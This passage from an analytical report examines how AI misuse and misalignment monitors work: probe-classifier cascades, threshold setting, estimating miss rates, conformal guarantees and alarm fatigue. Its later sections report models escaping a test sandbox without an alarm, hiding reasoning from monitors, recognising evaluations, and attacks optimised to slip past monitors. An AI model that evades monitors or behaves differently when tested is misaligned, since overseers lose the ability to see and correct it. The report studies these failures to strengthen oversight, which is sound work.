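The figures for both cascades imply that the newer second stage would use about 64 units of compute, on the table's scale, if it read all traffic. The older exchange classifier used 150. Newer models and better software therefore cut compute by a factor of about 2.3, and the two-stage cascade cut it by another 2.3. Cunningham and colleagues put the first factor at 3, which would leave only 1.8 for the cascade. Their figures are not quite consistent, perhaps because several are approximate, but on either estimate the cascade contributed no more than half of the fivefold saving. The probe cut compute by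 a further factor of eight.

The production system adds very little to the computation of the model it guards. If the last-generation system adds 23.7%, and the production system uses 3.5% as much computation as that system, it adds about 0.8%. Anthropic reports roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The percentage is smaller when the same classifiers guard a larger model.

An operator could escalate fewer cases. On stored attacks, a cascade of this kind let fewer through than the Haiku classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computation, which would mean escalating about 1% of cases. The production system escalates 5.5%, so it uses several times more computation on second checks. This seems sensible, because the second stage never checks an attack that the first stage misses. The second stage refuses only about one in 110 of the exchanges it receives.

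### Averaging two scores

When the probe escalates an exchange, the production system keeps the probe's score and combines it with the classifier's:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

Suppose the system refuses when z is above 0. If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −1, z is 0.65 and the system refuses. With the same probe score, the classifier's score would have to be below about −2.4 to prevent the refusal.

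Cunningham and colleagues tested such combinations, called ensembles, on the same stored attacks and with the same limit on false alarms as the probe alone. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped far more attacks than either did alone. Combining the Haiku classifier with the smaller external one helped only modestly, even though this pair takes more computation than the first. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the test data, which inflates the results for all the pairs, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

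The likely reason is that the probe and the classifier make different errors, which partly cancel when their scores are averaged. If two scores have the same standard deviation s and a correlation ρ, their average has a standard deviation of s√((1 + ρ)/2). This is 29% smaller than s when ρ = 0, and the reduction shrinks to zero as ρ rises to 1.

A small reduction in noise can prevent many misses when the false-alarm rate has to be very low. Suppose each monitor's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless exchanges and on 4 for harmful ones. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a single monitor needs a threshold of 3.09 and misses 18% of harmful exchanges. Averaging two such monitors gives these results:

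| Correlation between the two monitors' errors | Threshold for 0.1% false alarms | Harmful exchanges missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.09 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 3.01 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 2.68 | 6% |
| 0 | 2.19 | 0.5% |

On the attack data, the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores had with each other. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because two accurate monitors should also agree when both are right. All three learned from the same kind of training data, but the external classifiers are language models that read the text, while the probe reads the guarded model's activations. The probe therefore plausibly makes mistakes on different inputs than the classifiers do.

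McKenzie and colleagues saw a similar effect with weaker monitors. Adding a one-billion-parameter language model to the probe improved the results, even though the model alone did worse than the probe.

### Sending on only the doubtful cases

Anthropic's probe escalates every exchange that scores above a single threshold. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Only prompts that score in between go to a language model, which makes the final decision.

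The recall of this arrangement is a + b·r₂, where a is the share of attacks above the upper threshold, b is the share between the two thresholds, and r₂ is the share of attacks the language model catches among those it receives. Suppose the probe puts 60% of attacks above the upper threshold, 38% in the middle and 2% below, and the language model catches 90% of those it receives. Recall is then 0.60 + 0.38 × 0.9 = 94%. If the language model had to confirm every alarm, recall would be 0.98 × 0.9 = 88%. The disadvantage is that no second check corrects the probe when it scores a harmless prompt above the upper threshold.

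The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. If prompts cost the same on average, that budget covers sending only 2% of them to Flash, so the two results probably describe different threshold settings. Most of the error bars overlap, so the ranking of the settings is uncertain. The saving is clearly large, though, because the cascade runs Flash so rarely. Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

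McKenzie and colleagues rank all conversations by probe score and send the doubtful ones, the k% nearest the middle of the ranking, to a language model. They average the two scores for those conversations and keep the probe's score for the rest. Combined with the probe, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters did as well when run on only 40% of the cases as it did alone on all of them. This reduces use of the language model by a factor of 2.5, far less than the Gemini cascade did. Their cascade came close to the best language model they tried, a prompted Llama with 70 billion parameters, but did not outperform it. It used much less computation than that model.

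Their selection rule suits their test data, in which half of the conversations were high-stakes, so high-stakes and low-stakes conversations meet in the middle of the ranking. In real traffic, perhaps one exchange in a thousand is harmful, and the middle of the ranking consists of harmless conversations. With k = 10, the rule would send cases between the 45th and 55th percentiles to the expensive check, while most harmful ones would be in the top few per cent. An operator would have to centre the band on the alarm threshold instead. The results are also reported as AUROC, so they don't show how much the cascade improves recall at a false-alarm rate of 1% or less.

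### Setting thresholds under a budget

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem from statistics, states which cases to flag when there is a limit on false alarms. For a case x, define the likelihood ratio

L(x) = P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless),

which measures how much more common x is among harmful cases than among harmless ones. Among all rules that flag at most a given share of harmless cases, none has a higher recall than flagging the cases with the highest L(x). If the limit falls within a group of cases with equal ratios, the rule flags a random part of that group.

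In the first stage of a cascade, the limit comes from the computing budget. An operator who can spend B per case can escalate a share e = (B − c₁)/c₂. Almost all traffic is harmless, so this is also very nearly the share of harmless cases that the first stage may flag. Take a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, that a probe sorts into four bands:

| Probe score | Harmless exchanges | Harmful exchanges | Likelihood ratio |
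|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 1,000 | 60 | 600 |
| High | 9,000 | 30 | 33 |
| Medium | 90,000 | 9 | 1 |
| Low | 899,900 | 1 | 0.01 |

With a budget of about 10,000 second checks, the operator should check the top two bands, which contain 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges. With 55,000, or 5.5% of traffic, the operator can also check a random half of the medium band, which raises the expected number of harmful exchanges checked to 94.5. Checking all three bands takes about 100,000 checks and covers 99.

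No other way of allocating the checks finds more harmful exchanges on average. A check in the high band finds one about once in 300 tries, compared with once in 10,000 in the medium band, so moving checks from the high band to the medium one would find fewer. Returns also diminish quickly in this example, where the first 10,000 checks reach 90 harmful exchanges and the next 90,000 reach nine.

Any score that ranks cases in the same order as their likelihood ratios leads to the same choices, so the operator doesn't need to know the ratios. A probe whose probabilities are wrong can still be an ideal first stage if it ranks cases correctly.

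A limit on refusals sets the final threshold in the same way, now using both scores. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the likelihood ratio for the pair of scores is the product of the separate ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. A well-calibrated score z is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio plus a constant, so adding the two scores with equal weights is then the best way to combine them. This may be why equal weights worked almost as well as any others for Anthropic's probe and classifier.

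The lemma doesn't determine how to divide money between checking more cases and acting on more alarms. McKenzie and colleagues mention a framework by Hua and colleagues (2025) that uses the lemma to maximise recall while weighing the cost of monitoring against the cost of intervening.

Alternatively, an operator can assign a weight to each kind of error. In their error measure, Kramár and colleagues use weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. With these weights, reducing false alarms on ordinary traffic by 0.1 percentage points offsets missing another 1% of attacks. Security professionals who ask harmless questions about cybersecurity get much less protection from false alarms than other users do.

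Because the data are finite, each pair of thresholds tested gives a single combination of cost and error. To meet a budget between the costs of two pairs, an operator can apply one pair to a random part of the traffic and the other to the rest. If one pair escalates 2% of traffic and the other 8%, an even split escalates 5% and has an error rate halfway between the two pairs' rates.

All of these methods assume that future traffic will resemble the data used to set the thresholds, but attackers have a reason to make it differ. In the table above, only one harmful exchange in 100 has a low score. If attackers found a way to get low scores for half of the harmful exchanges, the first stage would miss at least that half at any practical budget.

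### Cascades in 2026 system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests published at its release, describes a cascade for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. The first stage consists of fast classifiers, some of which read the model's activations. It mainly detects the topic, which is much easier than deciding whether a particular answer is dangerous. Any message that a classifier flags goes to a language model trained to reason about safety rules, which decides whether to block the answer.

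Escalating a message when any one classifier flags it catches more harmful messages but sends more messages to the expensive check, a tradeoff the arithmetic supports for a first stage. If two classifiers with independent errors each caught 95% of harmful messages and flagged 3% of harmless ones, together they would catch 99.75% of the harmful messages and escalate about 6% of the harmless ones.

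For higher-risk uses, the activation classifiers also run while the model is writing. When one triggers, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until a separate check finishes, then either blocks the answer or resumes it. A false alarm in the first stage therefore delays the answer rather than blocking it.

On a deliberately difficult set of cases, the whole cascade had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. OpenAI also reports recall on prompts and answers separately:

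| Domain | Prompts | Answers | Overall | Overall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The last column assumes that the overall figure counts a case as caught if the cascade flags either the prompt or the answer. If so, the prompt check in cybersecurity misses almost every case that the answer check misses, and adding it raises recall by less than one percentage point. A second check by the same monitor adds much less than a check by a monitor that makes different errors. The recall figures come without a false-alarm rate, so they don't show how much harmless work the cascade interrupts.

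OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the model with its safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the earlier models. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. The test did not separate the model's own refusals from the cascade's.

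OpenAI accepts "significant compute cost" for one of Astra's monitors, which looks for misaligned behaviour such as deleting files without permission. It reads the model's reasoning and actions in all external use that involves tools. Because it runs alongside the model instead of holding up each action, some harm may occur before it intervenes.

Anthropic has also applied its design to cybersecurity. SC Media reports that the system card for Claude Fable 5 describes a first stage that screens the model's activations and a classifier that makes the final decision on anything the first stage flags. The system blocks some requests and sends others to a less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic said that this fallback occurs in under 5% of sessions, a figure that includes justified fallbacks.

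That is a hundred times the 0.05% of the weapons classifiers, but it is a rate per session, and a session can contain many queries. If each query independently had a 0.05% chance of a refusal, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 1% in a session of 20 queries and almost 5% in a session of 100. Anthropic also chose cautious thresholds for Fable 5 to release it sooner. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms for the later Fable 5.1 than Fable 5 had at launch, although its safeguards still respond more readily than those on Claude Opus 5.

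## How well a learned monitor's miss rate can be known

OpenAI's cascade caught 94.8% of the difficult biology cases in its test set, but without a formal definition of harmful advice, nobody can prove what share it will catch in the future. Evidence about a learned monitor's miss rate has to come from known failures. The evidence is stronger when there are more of them and when future failures closely resemble them.

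### Counting misses

Suppose a monitor catches all n failures in a test, and the failures are independent samples of those it will face in use. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a monitor catches all of 30 failures, that shows only that its miss rate is below about 9.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures if the monitor misses none, about 4,700 if it misses one, and about 6,300 if it misses two.

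Only failures count towards n. Harmless cases are plentiful, so an operator can easily measure the false-alarm rate precisely. But if one case in 10,000 is a failure, a random sample needs about 30 million cases to contain 3,000 failures. Someone also has to find the failures without relying on the monitor, because its alarms don't include the failures it missed. If a monitor misses 10 harmful exchanges in a million, reviewers who read 10,000 random unflagged exchanges have only about a 10% chance of finding any of the 10.

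A second monitor can help estimate the miss rate. Suppose monitor A catches 150 failures and monitor B catches 120, including 100 that A also catches. If their errors are independent, A's recall is about 100/120, or 83%, which implies about 180 failures in total. Together they catch 170, so both miss about 10. If they instead share a blind spot and both miss 60, A's recall is only 65%, but the counts of caught failures would be the same.

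The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the miss rate of a monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations, using examples that people had found by hand. It treats the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds. The estimated miss rate may be too low, because cheating that is hard for people to spot may also be hard for the monitor to spot.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several kinds of test for the monitors on its internal agents, including recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. Audits use real traffic but may contain very few failures. Simulated attacks provide as many failures as testers need, but real failures may look different.

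### Intervals for Anthropic's vulnerability counts

Anthropic's testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the last-generation system and one in 198,000 queries to the production system. The rate per query fell by a factor of 3.7. If vulnerabilities turned up independently at a constant rate, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, which gives these intervals:

| System | Vulnerabilities found | 95% interval per thousand queries |
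|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Production system | 1 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

All four intervals overlap, but rates with overlapping intervals can still differ, so a direct comparison is more informative. Of the queries sent to the production and last-generation systems, 22% went to the production system. If the two were equally vulnerable, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22% chance of being the production system's. There would then be a 15% chance of it having at most one, so the evidence of an improvement is weak.

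The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as vulnerable as the old one, the chance of finding so few would be about 4.5%. This is somewhat better evidence that the newer designs are harder to break, but it combines different systems and tests.

The calculation also treats queries as independent samples, which they are not. A tester sends a query, studies the refusal, changes the wording and tries again, so each query depends on the earlier ones. Suppose 99 testers each sent 2,000 queries, and the results of any two queries from the same tester had a correlation of 0.01. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the 198,000 queries would then carry as much information as 198,000/(1 + 1,999 × 0.01), or about 9,400, independent ones.

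Hours of work may be a better measure of effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers found four attacks that got the last-generation system to answer all eight forbidden questions, and that each took 27 hours on average to find. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. These times are the testers' own estimates, and a single attack is little evidence of the average time needed to break the exchange classifier.

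What testing finds also depends on the testers' skill. Testers in the bounty programme sent 569,000 queries without finding an attack that made the two-stage cascade answer all eight questions in detail. Experts outside the programme later did find such an attack, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The number of vulnerabilities found does not give an estimate of the miss rate in use, because anyone who learns a working attack can reuse it, and one vulnerability can therefore lead to any number of missed answers. Testing the classifier alone also does not cover the whole system, since Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through.

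### Choosing a threshold from past failures

Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to flag a fixed share of ordinary conversations. This controls false alarms but leaves the miss rate uncontrolled. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can instead control the miss rate and leave false alarms uncontrolled. For a monitor that gives higher scores to more dangerous cases, the procedure is as follows:

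1. Collect n past failures that were not part of the monitor's training data, and compute the monitor's score for each.
2. Choose a target miss rate ε and calculate k = ε(n + 1), rounded down.
3. Set the threshold at the kth lowest of the n scores, and raise an alarm for every new case that scores at least that much. If k is zero, always raise the alarm.

The guarantee is

P(miss) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

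For nine past failures with scores of 0.31, 0.42, 0.55, 0.58, 0.63, 0.70, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.92, and a target miss rate of 20%, k = 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.42. If the next failure is like the first nine, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. The monitor misses it only if its score is one of the two lowest, and the probability of that is 2/10.

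This argument is valid if the old failures and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. We need no assumptions about how the monitor works or how good it is.

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to warning systems for cars and robots. With 30 past failures and a target miss rate of 5%, k is 1, so the system warns unless the new case looks safer than all 30. The probability of a miss is at most 1/31, or 3.2%.

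The conformal guarantee is consistent with the counting rule, by which 30 catches out of 30 show only that the miss rate is below 9.5%. The counting rule applies to one particular monitor, whereas the conformal guarantee is an average over all the sets of 30 failures that the designer might have collected. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too high. With 30 failures, the chance that the threshold's true miss rate exceeds 5% can be as high as 0.95³⁰, or 21%. A designer who wants 95% confidence that this particular threshold misses fewer than 5% of failures needs a set of 59.

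| Past failures | Lowest miss rate that conformal prediction can guarantee on average | Upper limit for the chosen threshold at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 14.6% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| 99 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Luo and colleagues also prove a lower bound on false alarms for systems that rely only on how a new score ranks among those of past failures. With T past failures, such a system must raise false alarms on at least 1 − (T + 1)ε of harmless cases to guarantee a miss rate of ε. With 30 failures and a target of 0.1%, that is 97%. Having fewer failures to learn from therefore makes the monitor more conservative, however good its scores are.

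### Tests on driving and grasping

For the driving test, Luo and colleagues used recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore. An existing model predicted where nearby vehicles would go, and the system warned the driver if the predicted path of any vehicle came too close. When they set the warning threshold using 50 to 70 past failures, the miss rate stayed within the guarantee, and the false-alarm rate was generally well below 1%.

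In a second test, the system had to predict when a simulated robot gripper would fail to pick up an object. With a target miss rate of 5%, it missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. With a target of 10%, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%. When the researchers replaced the scores with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the guarantee, but false alarms rose to between 90% and 95%. A bad monitor can therefore have the same guarantee as a good one and differ only in its false alarm rate.

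In the driving test, the researchers pooled their recordings and split them at random 100 times into cases for setting the threshold and cases for testing, so the two sets resembled each other by design. The results confirm that the method works when its assumption holds, but don't show whether next year's traffic will satisfy it.

The assumption allows the base rate to change. The procedure uses only failures, so a chatbot provider doesn't need to know how common misuse is, and the guarantee still holds if misuse becomes ten times as frequent but otherwise stays the same.

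The guarantee applies to each failure separately, so misses may still occur together. Luo and colleagues note that this matters little to a driver who will rarely face more than one collision, but may worry a company with a large fleet. A provider with millions of users is in a similar position to that company.

The guarantee is also an average over conditions. Suppose 10% of dangerous driving situations occur in rain. A system that misses 32% of those and 2% of the rest has an overall miss rate of 5%, so it meets a 5% target but protects poorly in rain. Luo and colleagues suggest separate guarantees for different conditions as future work, though each would need its own set of past failures.

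### When future failures differ

If a new kind of failure appears, past failures no longer represent future ones. Suppose a monitor with a 5% miss rate misses 90% of a new kind of attack, which makes up 10% of future failures. Its overall miss rate rises to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90% = 13.5%. If no group of failures gains more than δ in its share of the total, a miss rate of ε can rise to at most ε + δ. The same shift can multiply a very low miss rate by much more than a high one. If the guaranteed miss rate is 0.1%, a new kind of failure that makes up 1% of the total, half of it missed, raises the rate sixfold, to about 0.6%.

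The Gemini probes that caught short attacks but missed nearly all long ones show how much a miss rate can vary with attack length. Kramár and colleagues made every test set differ from the data they used for training and setting thresholds. This gives a more realistic estimate of the miss rate than a random split, but it covers only the differences they thought to include.

Luo and colleagues propose collecting new failures when conditions change, which is practical if about 50 are enough. A method that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021 instead adjusts the threshold continually, making the monitor more sensitive after each miss and slightly less sensitive after each catch. The monitor's average miss rate then approaches the target no matter how the failures change. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies this kind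 of method to systems that learn by trial and error.

The approach can be slow. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.05, the proof guarantees an average miss rate within one percentage point of the target only after 2,000 failures. The approach also requires feedback on each miss. A robot's operator learns when the robot drops a box, but a chatbot provider may never learn that someone has used a harmful answer.

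People who adapt to the monitor are harder to deal with than changes in traffic, because they look for the cases it misses. Even an unskilled person who can retry freely has about a 50% chance of getting past a monitor with a 0.5% miss rate within 139 independent attempts. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

The choice of attacks can also greatly change the measured miss rate. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AISI study in which one monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of standard sabotage attempts but up to 23% of optimised ones. Testing more standard attempts would have narrowed the interval around the lower figure, but it would not have shown how often the monitor missed optimised attempts.

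### Models that change or recognise a test

A monitor for AI agents also depends on how the monitored model behaves, which can change with each new version. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), says some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

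AISI had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. The monitor read the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A miss rate measured on the earlier models would have been too low for Mythos 5.2.

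The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't estimate how often the released model would escape in ordinary use.

Many monitors also read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, which helps less if the model can do more of its reasoning without writing. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens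 of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in real use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies the same two abilities. It finds that better base models and some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call these abilities imperfect indicators, but expect written reasoning to become less useful to monitors as models become more capable.

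A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B could distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use. This is a problem for conformal prediction, whose guarantee assumes that past and future cases are interchangeable. The guarantee can still hold if the difference doesn't affect the monitor's scores, but a model that represents the difference internally may behave differently because of it.

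Asking a model whether it thinks it is being evaluated, or reading what it writes, is not a reliable way to find out. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. In a more recent AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

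It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema finds little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the behaviour better or worse, and without such an estimate nobody can correct a measured miss rate for it.

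Monitors that read activations could still work when a model's written reasoning reveals nothing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the decline of text-based monitoring makes such tools more urgent for Anthropic, which already uses some in production. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary defence. Their miss rates are also hard to measure, because testers need examples of misbehaviour that the model does not put into words.

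### Proofs and tests compared

A proof doesn't depend on a sample of failures. Within its assumptions it also holds against attackers, so nobody can get past the braking rule by trying a million times. A proof can also support claims that testing can't. Testing would take three billion hours without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, which is about 340,000 years on a single machine.

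However, the model behind a proof can be wrong, as it was for the robot that strayed more than five metres from its path. Tests on the real robot included effects such as wheel slip, even if no one had thought of them. Luo and colleagues also argue for using data, since they consider systems with learned parts too complex to prove safe from first principles and accurate models hard to obtain.

The assumptions behind a proof are easier to check than those behind a measured miss rate. Engineers can list the proof's assumptions and test some while the system runs, for example by measuring how well the brakes work. The main assumption behind a measured miss rate is that future failures will resemble past ones. An operator can watch for changes in ordinary traffic but may never see the failures that matter most, which are those the monitor misses.

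A tested monitor can also cover harms that nobody knows how to define formally. For example, it might detect that a payment within an agent's limit is going to a fraudster. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, but an imperfect fraud check may still prevent more harm than a perfect check on payment amounts.

Suppose formal rules stop 60% of the harm an agent might do, while a learned monitor covers all the harm with a miss rate of 5%. If the monitor does equally well on the 40% that the rules don't cover, the two together miss 2%. But an attacker would concentrate on that 40%, where protection depends entirely on the monitor's miss rate against people trying to defeat it.

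## What false alarms do to operators, patients and vehicles

A low miss rate protects people only if someone or something acts on the alarms. This response is hard to sustain when failures are rare, because most alarms are false even if the monitor is accurate.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor checks a million cases, 10 of which are failures, and flags 500 cases, including 9 of the failures. Its recall is 90%, and it wrongly flags only 491 of the 999,990 harmless cases, or about 0.05%. But a person who responds to its alarms finds a real failure only 1.8% of the time.

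With a base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are correct is

br / (br + (1 − b)f).

Better recall hardly changes the share of alarms that are correct. If the monitor caught all 10 failures, 2.0% of its alarms would be correct. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise the share to 3.5%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only nine of the million cases.

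The classic statement of this problem comes from computer security, where monitors look for intruders among many ordinary users. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits how well such systems perform. People commit the fallacy when they judge an alarm by the monitor's accuracy and forget how rare failures are. Axelsson's journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the false-alarm rate an operator needs may sometimes be unattainably low.

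*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive for the operator, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times. Waiting can help because a second alarm about the same user adds a lot of evidence. With the figures above and independent errors, a user who triggers two alarms is a real intruder about 97% of the time. Errors are rarely independent, though, since a harmless user with odd habits may set off the same alarm every day. A real intruder can also do damage while the operator waits.

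### When an alarm is worth raising

A monitor can be worth having even if 98% of its alarms are false. Let p be the probability that a case is a failure, L the loss from a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. Assume that the fallback prevents the whole loss and that a correct alarm costs nothing. Raising the alarm then has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and staying silent has an expected cost of pL. The monitor should therefore raise the alarm when

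pL > (1 − p)A, which is the same as p > A/(A + L).

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%.

The rule applies to each case separately, so an average over all alarms can mislead. Suppose L = 100A, and the 100 highest-scoring alarms in the example contain 8 of the 9 failures that the monitor catches. The operator's choices are then:

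| Alarms acted on | False alarms | Failures missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 1,000A |
| The top 100 | 92 | 2 | 292A |
| All 500 | 491 | 1 | 591A |

Of the 500 alarms, 1.8% are correct, which is above the 1% threshold. But only one of the bottom 400 (0.25%) is correct, and acting on those 400 doubles the total cost.

This calculation treats A as a fixed amount, such as the price of a wasted inspection. That is reasonable if the fallback takes over automatically, as in a Simplex system, and nobody can turn the monitor off. If a person has to respond, a false alarm may also slow their response to the next alarm, which may do more harm than the wasted inspection.

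### Alarms at the hospital bedside

Intensive-care monitors track vital signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading passes a limit. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* cites an international standard that defines an alarm as actionable if staff are expected to intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. Fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms meet this definition.

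Other estimates differ widely. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms were false. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false, and another in which 16.9% had a proper cause.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how studies define a false alarm. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* gives the example of an alarm for a brief drop in blood oxygen. The alarm is accurate, but nobody needs to intervene. Studies that classify alarms by whether the reading was correct count this one as valid. A better test of a monitor is whether harm would have followed without a response, and by that test the alarm is false.

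The number of alarms matters as well as the share that are false. According to research on clinical alarm systems, nurses have to respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, or one every 4 to 10 minutes. If 23% of 400 alarms are actionable, the other 308 interrupt someone without helping the patient.

Staff who hear this many alarms may stop reacting to them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* reports that caregivers disable, silence or ignore alarms, or respond slowly. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work and found that they responded more slowly when more nonactionable alarms had sounded in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so part of the delay may have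 another cause. For example, a very sick patient can set off more alarms and also leave the nurse less time to answer them.

Evidence of how nurses feel is an even weaker guide to what they miss. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites a finding that fatigue increases as the share of false alarms rises from 30% to 70%, but a tired nurse may still answer every alarm.

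Some patients have died after staff failed to respond to alarms. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Food and Drug Administration have both attributed some of these deaths to alarm fatigue. In a 2013 alert, *Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals*, the Joint Commission counted 98 alarm-related incidents reported between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. Hospitals reported these voluntarily, so the true number was probably higher. Alarm fatigue did not cause all of them, and in some the settings were wrong or the alarm was too quiet to hear. The Joint Commission made alarm safety a national goal for 2014.

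Hospitals can remove many false alarms by adjusting alarm limits to each patient. For example, an athlete with a resting heart rate of 45 will repeatedly set off an alarm with a lower limit of 50. Lowering the limit to 40 stops those alarms but delays the warning if the athlete's heart does slow down.

### Experiments on trust in alarms

Laboratory experiments can vary the share of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, some of them false, in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*. About 90% of the volunteers matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, so if they expected a quarter to be true, they answered about a quarter. Most of the others answered either nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

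Matching the share of alarms answered to the share that are true is a poor strategy when a person cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 60% of alarms are true, and ignoring a true alarm does as much harm as answering a false one. Someone who answers every alarm makes the right choice 60% of the time. Someone who answers a random 60% of them is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If ignoring a true alarm does much more harm, as it usually does with safety monitors, answering every alarm has an even larger advantage.

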